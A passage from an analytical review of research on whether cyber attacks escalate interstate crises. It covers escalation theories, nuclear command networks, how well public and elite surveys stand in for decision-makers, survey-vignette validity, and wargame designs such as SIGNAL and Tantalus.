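| Pull Out the Big Guns | Frequent international crises | States try more aggressive hacks and are less willing to tolerate them |
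| Escalation Inversion | An acute crisis in which war seems likely | States hack early, which starts or speeds up the war |

Pressure Release closely resembles Jensen and Valeriano's claim that cyber options help leaders step back. Healey and Jervis accept that it describes the record so far. But cyber conflict developed after the Cold War, when the major powers were generally avoiding armed conflict with one another. The restraint may therefore have come from the period rather than from anything special about hacking.

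Healey and Jervis base their case for Spark on a trend toward larger cyber forces and more severe attacks. The US military's central cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, while attacks progressed from fairly modest spying to blackouts in Ukraine. They argue that this trend doesn't merely reflect a growing number of computers to hack, because states have also taken greater risks with old techniques. Chinese hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns in 2008 and only collected intelligence, while Russian hackers in 2016 stole emails in much the same way and released them to influence the election.

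This is a good answer to the skeptic, but it shows only that hacking has become more aggressive, not that it is any closer to causing a war. Healey and Jervis themselves say that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with armed force.

The Escalation Inversion starts from the advantages of attacking first. An exploit may stop working as soon as the enemy fixes a flaw, so a state that expects war anyway would rather use it before then. Healey and Jervis compare this to the early Cold War, when the United States wanted to keep nuclear bombers at bases near the Soviet Union. The bombers would have been threatening and easy to destroy, which would have given Soviet leaders a reason to strike early in a crisis. A country that boasts about its hackers while leaving its own networks exposed creates a similar temptation. The temptation exists as long as leaders believe an attack could be decisive,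 even if it would not be.

In recent wars, cyber attacks have come both before and after the fighting began. Russia hacked Ukrainian targets before its 2022 invasion, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), but Hamas began its cyber attacks twelve minutes after its assault on Israel in October 2023. Israel appears to have waited nearly a week after its first airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 before launching a major cyber attack. Russia's hacking also gave early warning of the invasion, so a state planning a surprise attack has a reason not to hack first. These cases are an imperfect test because the attackers had already chosen war, while Healey and Jervis are also concerned with crises that leaders still hope to control.

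The 2023 game fits Pull Out the Big Guns, since players hacked more as the stakes rose, though the order of play weakens the comparison. It also partly supports the Escalation Inversion. Nearly half of the teams with only the exploit attacked Other State's nuclear command before any invasion, so there was a real temptation to attack early. Whether such attacks would have led to war depends on how an opponent would have responded, and the game had no opponent.

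The game couldn't test Spark because its crisis began with an uprising. The closest test is Jensen and Valeriano's simulation in three countries, where a cyber trigger made almost no difference. This is slight evidence against Spark, although the respondents were ordinary citizens.

### When spying looks like preparation for an attack

A state might also use force because it expects a cyber attack. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Cunningham consider what the United States or China might do if it discovered the other's hackers in an important network during a crisis.

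A serious cyber attack usually requires months of work inside the target's network. The intruders have to learn how it is set up and make sure they can get back in. Spies do much the same things, so a victim that discovers intruders often can't tell whether they are spying or preparing an attack. The intruders can also change their purpose. There is some evidence that the hackers behind Ukraine's first blackout, in 2015, originally came to spy. A Chinese military text from 2013 notes that it may take only a keystroke to turn surveillance into an attack.

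The intruding government also cannot easily reassure its rival. If it admits to the intrusion, it will probably lose its access, and its rival cannot verify a promise only to spy. Booth and Reddie list this uncertainty about an intruder's purpose as one reason traditional models of deterrence fit cyberspace poorly.

Buchanan and Cunningham suggest four reasons why the victim might then use force:

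- It may want to strike before the intruders disable its weapons or communications.
- It may take the intrusion as proof that the other side wants war.
- Its leaders may be surprised and angry, which makes people more willing to take risks.
- The specialists who would recognize a routine intrusion may not be in the room.

They also say the crisis could stay calm if leaders think the hackers can't do much damage, or if leaders take the threat seriously but have stronger reasons to avoid a war.

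In 1998, during a period of tension with Iraq, the United States found intruders in its military networks, and a senior general worried that they could disrupt a troop deployment. Investigators eventually traced the hack to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The episode shows how easily officials can misread an intrusion, but the United States had time to investigate and didn't respond with force.

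Buchanan and Cunningham had no Sino-American crisis to study, so they looked at how each government prepared for one. A secret American directive from 2012 required the president's approval for any cyber operation, including spying, that was likely to have serious consequences. The Trump administration later gave commanders more freedom. Chinese military writers recognized that spying and preparation for attack look alike, but they didn't discuss the danger that a rival who discovered an intrusion during a crisis might respond with force.

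This silence is hard to interpret. Chinese officers may have overlooked the danger, which would make an accident more likely, or they may have thought intrusions weren't worth fighting over. Buchanan and Cunningham think the first explanation is more likely but acknowledge their evidence could fit the second. They conclude only that the risk "cannot be dismissed."

The vulnerable teams in the 2023 game come close to the situation they describe. These teams learned in the middle of a crisis that an enemy could get into their nuclear command system. Their intelligence service described the access as a means of attack, so they weren't in doubt about its purpose. If people who know that an enemy can disable their nuclear weapons don't use them first, people who only suspect it should have less reason to.

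But Buchanan and Cunningham worry about any use of force, including conventional strikes and hacking. In the second scenario, 92 percent of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit, compared with 82 percent of teams with only an exploit. Vulnerability may have pushed some teams to hack first, but the difference is only about four teams. Reading about a weakness in a briefing is also less of a shock than discovering an intruder, so the game was a poor test of whether anger would lead to force.

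### How the network is built

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit in the game unusually powerful. They note that a real one could hardly do as much unless the enemy ran its nuclear forces through a highly centralized system with few backups. In her 2026 article *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider builds a theory around this point, arguing that the danger depends on the structure of the network under attack.

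Two features matter most. A network may depend on a few large hubs, or it may spread its work over many small sites with several routes between them. And it may serve only nuclear forces, or it may be "entangled," meaning that conventional forces use it too. Schneider predicts a different main risk for each combination:

| | A few large hubs | Many small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | A state uses nuclear weapons because it misreads a conventional attack | Someone uses nuclear weapons by accident |
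| Nuclear forces only | A state deliberately strikes first | Safest, but least efficient and most expensive |

The reasoning about deliberate strikes resembles the 2023 game's findings about confidence. If a whole nuclear force depends on one command center, an attacker who can hack that center may believe a first strike would succeed. With many backups, the attacker can't be sure. If conventional and nuclear forces share a network, a state may hack a data center to hinder an enemy's conventional air force without realizing, or without caring, that the center is also used to warn of nuclear attack.

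Real systems mix these features. Early warning once relied on a handful of satellites, but the United States now uses many kinds of sensors. Hackers would struggle to disable them all, though the data flow into a few large processing centers. Schneider considers the command centers the most dangerous targets and also among the hardest to reach.

Schneider is more worried about hackers who corrupt data than about those who shut systems down. If nuclear forces are on alert and their operators begin to see errors on their screens, the operators may have to decide within minutes whether the errors are a fault or the start of an attack. She thinks this could make accidental nuclear use much more likely. Yet she also says that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, citing the 2023 game and incidents from the Cold War.

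No experiment has tested the theory. The 2023 game gave every team with an exploit the same powerful version, so it can't show whether a less reliable one would have made teams more cautious. Researchers could find out fairly easily by changing the stated chance of success. If Schneider is right, a lower chance should reduce the number of teams that attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

### Restraint by victims, temptation for attackers

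Supporters of the firebreak view can reply that people hold back even in severe crises. In the Naval War College games that Schneider reviewed, the American teams never responded, even to very large cyber attacks. This is good evidence that victims don't lose their restraint as soon as a crisis becomes acute.

The 2023 game supports this reply less than it seems to, because the vulnerable teams had not been hacked and they refrained from nuclear use, which most players opposed for other reasons. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as leader for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal. Teams were much less reluctant to use conventional force, although they were responding to an invasion.

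Healey and Jervis conclude from the firebreak that if Americans wouldn't take even a deadly cyber attack very seriously, an enemy in a crisis has less reason not to try such a "potshot." Like doubt about who attacked, the firebreak would then lead to milder responses but more attacks.

The potshot argument works only if attackers expect restraint. Players in the 2023 game often did, since they saw their exploit as a low-risk option, whereas the earlier Naval War College players feared that hacking could lead to nuclear war. The strength of the exploit may explain this difference better than the balance of forces does, since few attackers would pass up a hack they expected to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. The earlier American teams had superior conventional forces and may not have needed to hack, while the two countries in the 2023 game were equal and an exploit could give one of them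 an advantage. But when the researchers asked how a stronger or weaker enemy would have changed their plans, at least 40 percent of respondents in each case said they would have used cyber operations more.

Neither set of games shows how a government would respond if hackers succeeded in disabling its nuclear forces. The Naval War College games had no comparison group that suffered physical attacks. The 2023 players knew an enemy could disable their nuclear weapons, but no enemy did. To test the firebreak where it matters most, researchers would have to tell some teams that hackers had cut off their nuclear forces and others that bombs had done so, and compare their responses.

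## Whether publics and cadets stand in for the officials who decide

A president or prime minister would decide how to answer a serious cyber attack, with advice from a few ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs. Hardly any of these people take part in survey experiments. Most respondents are ordinary Americans, and the cadets at West Point are still years away from advising a president. Officials and experts have been studied less, but they too see cyber operations as less escalatory than physical ones. The public is therefore probably a fair guide to the direction of the effect, but it is a poorer guide to its size and to how many officials would favor force in the first place.

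### What practitioners and experts think

Sinnott's Stanford dissertation, *The cyber spiral?* (2024), reports survey experiments on security practitioners, including members of the US military. The practitioners judged cyber activity to be "decidedly less escalatory than kinetic activity." This is what the firebreak view predicts, and these respondents are much closer to real decisions than an online panel is. The dissertation's abstract gives no sample sizes or percentages, so the difference can't be compared with the 13 points that Kreps and Schneider found among the public.

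Sinnott also reports a "great chasm" between how the US military and the US public make decisions about emerging technologies, but the abstract doesn't say which group is more forceful. This difference need not undermine the firebreak, because soldiers and civilians could both take a hack less seriously than a bombing and still disagree about how much force to use in response to either.

Uncertainty about technology had almost no effect on the practitioners' decisions, while their assessment of the risk of escalation mattered a great deal. The West Point cadets explained their choices in a similar way. Uncertainty about technology probably means not knowing how well a new weapon will work, which is different from not knowing who used it, so doubt about who launched an attack could still restrain people.

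Nearly all of Sinnott's US military respondents fell into three groups of roughly equal size, each with its own logic for making decisions. A study that reports only an average would hide these differences. Suppose one group would always answer a deadly blackout with air strikes and the other two never would. A survey would show about 33 percent support, but the advice the president received would depend on which officers gave it.

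Which advisers take part in a decision does seem to matter. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) collected 2,881 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They argue that advisers' attitudes toward force shape what the state does, even though the president makes the final decision. If so, predicting a decision from even a perfect survey of officials would also require knowing which of them the president would consult.

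In *Evaluating Escalation*, Lin-Greenberg (2023) asked foreign policy experts from several countries about a range of military actions and built an escalation ladder from their answers. Actions ranked higher the more visible they were and the more they put forces physically on the scene. A cyber operation usually has neither feature, which would put it on a low rung.

This suggests that experts may not be reacting to the word "cyber". If they are reacting to visibility, they should rank a hack that sets a refinery on fire on live television well above one that quietly corrupts a database, and an open commando raid above a secret one. This is close to Kreps and Schneider's suggestion about visible violence. But a ranking of actions can't isolate the effect of the weapon unless the harm is equal, since experts may rank an air strike above a hack because they expect the strike to do more damage.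 Ranking an action also doesn't show how experts would respond to it.

### Levels and effects

A public sample can misrepresent how many officials support force, or how much their support depends on whether the attack is cyber or conventional. The first row of this table uses Kreps and Schneider's figures for cyber and conventional attacks that kill thousands of Americans. The other two rows are invented.

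| Support for air strikes | After a conventional attack | After a cyber attack | Effect of the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 55% | 42% | −13 points |
| Cautious officials (invented) | 35% | 22% | −13 points |
| Officials who look only at the harm (invented) | 55% | 55% | 0 |

If real officials were more cautious than the public, the survey would badly overstate the chance of air strikes but measure the firebreak exactly. If officials considered only the harm an attack caused, the survey would be accurate about conventional attacks but wrong about the firebreak, which the experiment was meant to measure.

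The best general evidence on this comes from Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist who in 2022 gathered studies that had run the same experiment on elites and on ordinary people. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public in 39 of his 162 comparisons. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. After Kertzer corrected for this, only 19 remained, or about 12 percent of all the comparisons.

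Kertzer also compared how 5,741 American foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public answered 1,504 matched questions about foreign policy between 1975 and 2018. In the raw data, the correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986, where 1 would be a perfect match. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the range was 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the kind of people who become leaders rather than from what they learn in office. Researchers could account for this in the cyber experiments by giving more weight to respondents who resemble officials.

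A high correlation doesn't mean the two groups support force equally often, though. If support for each action on a list were 20 points lower among officials than among the public, the correlation could still be perfect.

Guntermann and Lenz checked Kertzer's work and found that his main result held under many changes to the analysis. They dropped 23 comparisons that they thought didn't belong, for instance because the question wasn't political, and pooled similar ones from the same study. The share with a significant difference rose from 12 to 23 percent, so most comparisons still showed none.

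Their more serious concern is that most of the experimental treatments had little effect on either group. Only 28 had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. When a change in wording affects neither group, their responses will look alike, but that similarity is little evidence of how they would respond to a change that mattered. Of the 28 treatments that affected the public, 12 (43 percent) had a significantly different effect on elites.

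That figure is probably a better guide to the firebreak than Kertzer's 12 percent, because the public does respond differently when malware replaces a missile. But it may still be too high. Selecting treatments with significant effects in the public sample tends to favor those whose effects chance has exaggerated, which makes the gap with elites look wider than it is. Guntermann and Lenz warn that 28 cases are too few for strong conclusions. A significant difference may also mean that elites responded to the treatment more strongly than the public did, not that they ignored it.

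### Why small samples of experts settle little

Officials are hard to recruit, so studies of them are often small. *The Birth of a Domain*, Reid's 2019 dissertation on why people fear cyber conflict and expect so much from it, reports one experiment on 1,000 US residents and another on 64 cyber experts. If a researcher split 64 experts evenly between a malware scenario and a missile scenario, the margin of error on the difference in their support for air strikes would be about 24 percentage points either way. With a margin that wide, the researcher couldn't reliably tell whether experts shared the public's 13-point gap or had no gap at all.

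The same weakness affects Kertzer's comparisons. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that it averages just 11 percent in political science. Many of the differences between elites and the public that were not statistically significant may therefore have been real.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which studied how people use AI advice to identify aircraft, argues that the public is often a good proxy for elites, especially when theory gives no reason to expect their preferences to differ. That assumption is reasonable for identifying aircraft but harder to defend for retaliation for a cyber attack, because officials may see secret evidence about who attacked, know what their own hackers could do in reply, and have to live with the consequences of a mistake.

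Those differences could have opposite effects. Secret evidence could remove the doubt that makes the public hesitate, while responsibility for the outcome could make an official more cautious. The effect of expertise is just as hard to predict, since it changed some answers in the survey about attacks on allies but made little difference in the Naval War College games.

Officials may not see cyber attacks more realistically than voters do, either. Reid argues that both groups fear such attacks far more than the historical record justifies. Nearly six in ten Americans said in a 2010 poll that a cyber attack on the Defense Department would be an act of war. In a 2008 campaign speech, Barack Obama listed nuclear, biological and cyber weapons as the three greatest threats of the century. If leaders and voters share these fears, they may also share the mental shortcuts behind the firebreak. But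 the restraint of players in the Naval War College games suggests that people can call a cyber attack an act of war without wanting to go to war over it.

*Wargames as Data* (2023) says that the effect of sampling on studies of cyber conflict probably needs more research. The obvious way to study it is to give officials and the public the same scenario. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) made a similar comparison using the aircraft task, which 9,000 adults in nine countries took in 2022 and West Point cadets took in May 2025. The researchers point out that the US Army draws its leaders overwhelmingly from West Point graduates, so cadets are more likely than most people to become senior officers. But most cadets won't, and the few who end up advising a president will first spend decades in the army and may think quite differently by then.

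The researchers could accept a three-year gap between the two surveys because identifying a plane doesn't depend on current events. Researchers running a cyber version would have to survey everyone at about the same time, because one deadly hack between surveys could change people's answers.

### When the public matters anyway

Officials who think differently from voters may still do what voters want. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes experiments that Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo ran on members of the Israeli parliament. The members were more willing to use military force when the public favored it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. For leaders who share this fear, a survey of voters measures one of the pressures on their decision.

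A modest change in opinion could have a large effect if it moves support across 50 percent. On Kreps and Schneider's figures, a president who would bomb another country only with majority support would do so after the conventional attack but not after the cyber attack, though the margin of error is wide enough that true support might be on the same side of 50 percent in both cases. An equally large drop from 85 to 72 percent might not change the president's decision, because most people would still support bombing.

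Public opinion constrains leaders most when people know about the attack, can see the response and have time to debate it. A president who has minutes to decide whether hackers have disabled the country's early-warning system can't wait to find out what the public thinks. Voters also can't easily punish a secret response. Surveys of the public are therefore more useful for predicting air strikes than covert hacking, and more useful for slow disputes than for the nuclear crises that worry Schneider most.

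Leaders can also change what the public wants. In early 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, researchers gave 4,144 Russians a fictional story about Latvia or Georgia. In some versions the neighbor changed the color of its passports, while in others it banned Russian children from learning Russian in primary school or paid for long-range missiles near the border. Some respondents also read a reaction from President Putin, which was calming in one version. *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* reports the results. If a leader can create support for a war, a survey taken before the leader has spoken may be a poor guide to how much freedom the leader will have.

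### Russians, and the missing Chinese

The best recent comparison between citizens of two rival powers is an experiment with 1,336 Americans and 2,000 Russians, published in the Journal of Cybersecurity in 2025. Both groups preferred to de-escalate, but the Americans were more willing to escalate, including by kinetic means. The Russian result agrees with Jensen and Valeriano's 2019 simulation, in which about half of the Russians also favored de-escalation. It is weaker evidence about the Kremlin, since Russians who prefer restraint in a survey might change their minds after a speech by Putin.

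The Americans' greater readiness to escalate may have to do with their country's power. *Hawks Become Us*, which draws on five surveys across the United States, China and Russia, argues that people become more hawkish when they feel that their own state is stronger than its rival. This research wasn't about cyber attacks, so applying it here is a guess. If it applies, American samples will tend to overstate how forcefully the citizens of weaker countries would respond. But people who are less willing to use force in general can still distinguish between a hack and a bomb, so the firebreak wouldn't necessarily be weaker or stronger elsewhere.

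Outside the United States, researchers have mostly sampled people in countries friendly to it. The railway experiment and the cyberterrorism survey by Shandler and colleagues both used Americans, Britons and Israelis. Lin-Greenberg's survey is one of the few studies to sample more widely, with experts from the United States, Singapore and India.

The most important gap is evidence from China. No published experiment appears to have compared how Chinese citizens or officials respond to cyber and kinetic attacks that do the same harm. Lack of access doesn't fully explain this gap, because *Hawks Become Us* used Chinese respondents and *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* surveyed 1,000 urban Chinese adults. When Jensen and Banks's players played China in a dispute over the South China Sea, they probably showed how Americans expect Chinese leaders to behave.

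A survey of the Chinese public would at least show whether the firebreak exists outside democracies that are friendly to the United States. It would be a weaker guide to what Chinese leaders would decide, because they don't have to win competitive elections and have more control over what people hear about an attack. The Chinese military writings that Buchanan and Cunningham studied come from people closer to those decisions, but the writings can't show how leaders would respond to a particular attack.

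## Whether choices in games and surveys predict choices in a crisis

Even if researchers could recruit a whole cabinet, its members would be responding to a hypothetical attack. They might picture the attack differently from how the researchers intended, they might have to choose from a list of responses that no real government faces, and their decisions would have no real consequences. These problems affect how large the firebreak looks more than whether it exists. But if participants don't believe that hackers did as much harm as a missile, their disbelief could account for a good part of the 13-point gap that Kreps and Schneider found.

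### What readers add to the scenario

A survey experiment works only if the words that differ between versions don't also change what respondents believe about the rest of the story. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call this condition information equivalence. It holds if a respondent would believe the same things about the background, such as who attacked and how hostile they are, whether the story described malware or a missile. Random assignment makes the people in the two groups similar, but it doesn't guarantee that they draw the same conclusions from different texts.

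In July 2015 Dafoe and colleagues tested the condition on a well-known experiment about whether democracies are reluctant to fight each other. They told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, describing it as a democracy to some and as not a democracy to others. Then they asked about ten other features of the country, including its religion, wealth, oil reserves and alliances. The shortest version of the story said nothing about these features, so if the condition held, both groups would have given the same answers, but they differed on all ten. People who had read the word "democracy" pictured a richer, whiter and more Christian country that was more likely to be an American ally.

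Asking respondents to think of the situation in general terms didn't help. Adding details about alliances, trade and military strength brought beliefs about those subjects closer together, but large differences remained on religion, race and oil.

The word "cyber" probably has a similar effect. A respondent who reads that hackers killed thousands may assume the true number is lower, or that engineers will have everything running again in a week. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in five readers of the cyber version doesn't believe anyone died, while everyone believes the missile version. Kreps and Das found that a deadly attack raised support for airstrikes by about 32 points compared with a theft. If deaths matter that much here too, disbelief alone would lower support by 0.2 × 32, or about 6 points, which is nearly half of the 13-point gap.

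Whether this is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to know. If malware damage really is easier to repair, officials will expect that in a crisis too, and the survey may predict their reaction to a typical cyber attack quite well. It would still be a poor test of the means-based view, which concerns attacks that do equal harm. A respondent's false belief about the attacker is a problem for both purposes, because switching from a missile to malware doesn't change who the enemy is.

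The usual remedy is to write a more detailed vignette, or to vary the details in a conjoint experiment. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this works only for the details the researcher thinks of, and that a story with too many fixed details becomes hard to believe. They prefer a story in which chance determines the factor being studied. In their version of the democracy experiment, a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The bullet either kills the president, and the army takes over, or hits the president's shoulder, and democracy survives. Respondents' other beliefs about the country then differed much less between the two versions. In another study, respondents judged China's military more hostile if it had shot down an American plane. That difference disappeared when the story instead had a Chinese plane fly dangerously close to the American one and either hit it or just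 miss.

In a cyber version, a hostile neighbor could order the destruction of a power station with both hackers and a missile crew standing by, and a mechanical fault would determine which of them carried it out. Respondents would then have no reason to imagine a different enemy or motive. They could still doubt the damage described, so researchers would have to ask how many people they thought had died and how long they expected repairs to take. Such checks take little effort but are uncommon. Dafoe and colleagues found any sign that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14 percent of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed.

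A conclusion can be right even when the experiment behind it fails a check. The democracy experiment failed its checks on beliefs about religion and oil, but its main finding held. Americans were less willing to attack a democracy in every version, and the effect was slightly larger in the version with the gunman. The firebreak might hold as well. But beliefs about deaths are more worrying than beliefs about oil, because there is direct evidence that deaths change how people want to respond.

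### Lists of answers and crises that end after one move

Most respondents have to pick a response from a list, but real governments can invent their own. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues that such lists constrain the outcome unrealistically, so he had participants write their own plans. He gave 28 people with military experience, working in seven teams, 30 minutes to advise a senior commander after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. All three teams whose scenario involved a plane with a crew of four recommended military strikes, but none of the four teams whose scenario involved a drone did.

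The three teams that recommended strikes were exactly the three, out of seven, that had lost a crew. If three teams had been picked at random, that match would occur only once in 35 tries, so even this small sample is informative. Lin-Greenberg also backed up the games with a survey experiment on military officers. People evidently make sharp distinctions between attacks without a list to prompt them. However, the games don't test the firebreak, because losing a crew is a greater harm than losing a machine.

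If both halves of a survey experiment use the same list of responses, much of the distortion from the list should cancel out when researchers compare the halves, because it should affect both. The distortion won't cancel out if the list omits a response that people want after only one kind of attack, or if, as in the West Point study, it leaves less room to escalate after a kinetic attack.

Lists of options cause more trouble when the players are launching the cyber attacks. In the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021), Kollars and Schechter explain that a game designer can look up a cruise missile's range and its chance of hitting the target, but no agreed figures exist for malware. Designers instead use menus of cyber tools, or cards that work a bit like spells, and players may trust these too much or too little. When players avoid cyber attacks, as the officials in the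 early Naval War College games did, they may fear escalation or may doubt that the tool would work. This uncertainty matters less for the firebreak, since an experiment on responses can state what the attack did.

Kollars and Schechter also describe how hard it is to run the same cyber game twice. The Naval War College repeated its 2017 game about critical infrastructure in 2019. By then the software, the rules for sharing information and some of the organizations had changed, and financial firms had moved quickly to cloud computing. If players had behaved differently the second time, researchers could not have told whether the cause was the players themselves or changes in the networks.

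Most of these studies also stop after one reply, while a real crisis can go on for weeks. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government answers a cyber attack with force 10 percent of the time and a missile attack 20 percent of the time. If the enemy attacks five times and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one forceful reply is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, for cyber attacks and 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, for missiles. Cyber attacks are still less likely to provoke force, but a government that looks very restrained in a one-move study has a good chance of using force before the crisis ends. The real chance could be lower if people get used to being hacked, or higher if they lose patience.

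One reason designers leave out later moves is that someone has to decide what happens once the other side can respond. In traditional games, a group of umpires known as the white cell decides. According to Lawfare, umpires can push a game toward the result its sponsor wants, for example to justify a weapons program. Lin-Greenberg left out a live opponent for a similar reason and accepts that this made his games less realistic. Games with fixed rules and no umpire can have live opponents, but they resemble board games more than cabinet meetings.

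### Nothing at stake

Players in a wargame can't get anyone killed or lose an election. Lin-Greenberg says that low stakes and compressed timelines may make people take more risks than they would in a real crisis. If so, the percentages in the surveys overstate real support for force. That would also limit the size of the firebreak. If only 10 percent of officials would really bomb another country after a conventional attack, support after a cyber attack couldn't be 13 points lower.

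Designers reply that a good game draws people in. Professionals know they may one day run an operation like the one they are playing, so they generally take it seriously. Schelling, who planned many games for the US government, thought that any scenario in which players became immersed would come to seem "either real or as one that could be real."

That is useful testimony about how a game feels, but a gripping game could still be a poor predictor of choices in a real crisis. David Banks, who ran the Island Intercept games with Jensen, writes in *wargaming research* that the method's foundations are poorly understood, and that many professionals regard wargaming as an art that nobody can evaluate systematically.

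For surveys, there is some evidence from real events. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit 2010) compares three national survey experiments about Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics at the same time. In the surveys, information increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes. The two real announcements had no discernible effect on the public, except among people exposed to them.

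Everyone in a survey experiment reads about the attack, but not everyone would see the same news in real life. Only 48 percent of Americans in the SolarWinds poll had seen some or a lot of coverage of that hack. If an experiment finds a 13-point effect and only 48 percent of the public learns the relevant fact, the effect on the whole public shrinks to about 6 points. This is a serious problem for surveys about obscure hacks. It matters much less for an attack that kills thousands, which everyone would hear about, and hardly at all for officials, who get briefings.

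### Players on the same team are not independent

Five people who have argued for three hours will tend to give similar answers on a questionnaire, because they heard the same arguments and perhaps deferred to the same colleague. Counting them as five separate pieces of evidence exaggerates how much the researchers know. Statisticians measure the problem with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

m is the number of people on each team, and r is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between teams. The value of r ranges from 0, when teammates' answers are no more alike than strangers' answers, to 1, when teammates all give the same answer.

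The 2023 nuclear crisis game had 580 players. If, for illustration, they all played in teams of five and the correlation between teammates' answers (r) were 0.3, which is a guess, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2. The players' surveys would then carry about as much information as 580 / 2.2, or 264, independent people. With an even split among the game's four conditions, each would have the equivalent of 66 people instead of 145. The margin of error on a difference between two conditions would rise from about 12 percentage points to about 17.

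Researchers can avoid the problem by counting each team as one observation. Lin-Greenberg does this because governments make crisis decisions collectively, but it leaves a small sample. In survey experiments where respondents answer alone and only once, each respondent can count as one observation. Surveys therefore give the most precise estimates of the firebreak, although games produce the most realistic discussions. The findings would be more credible if the two methods usually agreed.

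### The same question in a survey and a game

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used both a wargame and a survey experiment to test whether people are more likely to use nuclear weapons if they have "tailored" ones, which are designed for limited effects such as a small blast or an electromagnetic pulse.

Their wargame, SIGNAL, has three players who lead fictional countries on a map of hexagons. They compete for territory, resources and infrastructure over five rounds. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games these were all high-yield weapons, and in 216 games the two players had tailored weapons as well. The survey put 208 people through a similar story, in which a rival builds a military base, an unknown attacker launches a cyber attack, and a nuclear threat follows. Respondents advised their leader at each stage. These percentages follow from the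 regression results that Reddie and Goldblum report:

| Any use of nuclear weapons | High-yield only | High-yield and tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents who recommended it | 33% | 64% |
| Games in which it happened | 73% | 73% |
| Games in which it happened before the last round | 61% | 66% |

In the survey, tailored weapons nearly doubled the share of people who recommended nuclear use, but in the full game they made almost no difference. This gap is much too large to be due to chance.

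The answer options may partly explain this. Respondents with tailored weapons had three nuclear options instead of one, and they could recommend as many as they liked without penalty. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. In the game, players have to spend tokens to prepare a weapon, and their rivals can retaliate.

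Players in the game know which round is the last, and in about a tenth of the games they used nuclear weapons only in that round, when no one could punish them. When that round is excluded, tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 24 percent instead of 2 percent, though either increase could be due to chance.

SIGNAL also illustrates the design effect. Reddie and Goldblum analyzed nuclear use by game and again by player, and took the similar results as a sign that the choice of unit doesn't matter much. But the estimated effect is identical to three decimal places, and the uncertainty around it is smaller in the player analysis by a factor of exactly the square root of two. That would happen if the player analysis had counted each game twice, once for each nuclear-armed player. In the formula, m is 2 and r is 1, so the design effect is 2 and the 850 players provide as much information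 as 425 independent observations. Neither analysis found a significant effect, so the conclusion doesn't change, but the player analysis adds no evidence.

Low stakes may help explain the 73 percent rate of nuclear war in SIGNAL, because people chasing points on a map will do things that cabinets won't. In the 2023 nuclear crisis game, only 9 percent of teams used nuclear weapons even after an invasion, and no government has used one in war since 1945. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) say in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that they gave up some realism to keep the game simple enough to identify causes. They meant SIGNAL for comparing conditions, so its raw frequency of nuclear war isn't a forecast.

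The exact size of the firebreak effect is doubtful where researchers have measured it only in surveys, as with the 13-point gap. But effects aren't always larger in surveys than in games. In Jensen and Valeriano's 2019 survey, having cyber options hardly changed how many people wanted to escalate, while in their 2024 wargames with Whitt it reduced escalation. Nobody appears to have compared malware with a missile of equal effect in both a survey and a game.

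### What Tantalus can and can't show about deterrence

Tantalus, the game Booth and Reddie describe, fixes some of SIGNAL's problems. According to Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, each game lasts a random number of rounds from 12 to 18, so players can't save an attack for the final round. Three players build up their countries' mining, infrastructure and manufacturing while fending off each other.

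Booth and Reddie compared players' plans before and after they received threats. They found that a threat was just as likely to stop a planned cyber attack as a planned kinetic one, but that players used threats far less often against cyber attacks. They conclude that governments are neglecting an effective way to stop cyber attacks.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the players decided when to make a threat. If they threatened would-be hackers only when they expected it to work, threats would have succeeded less often in the situations where they made none. To rule this out, the researchers would have to assign the threats at random. Booth and Reddie's article also gives no percentages or margins of error, so "just as likely" could cover a fairly large difference.

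A game's rules also affect how well it predicts choices in a crisis. *Contextualizing and Characterizing Cyber Deterrence* (Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a player who makes a threat and suffers the attack anyway gets an advantage when hitting back. This makes threats against hackers more believable than they are in reality, where the victim may have trouble proving who attacked. The game does include some of this uncertainty, because players learn who carried out certain attacks only several rounds later.

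Tantalus doesn't test the firebreak, either. Kelvin and colleagues say that cyber, kinetic and nuclear attacks in the game differ in how much damage they do, how much that damage varies, and how likely they are to hurt the attacker. Players may have tolerated cyber attacks because those attacks did less harm, as the effects-based view would predict.

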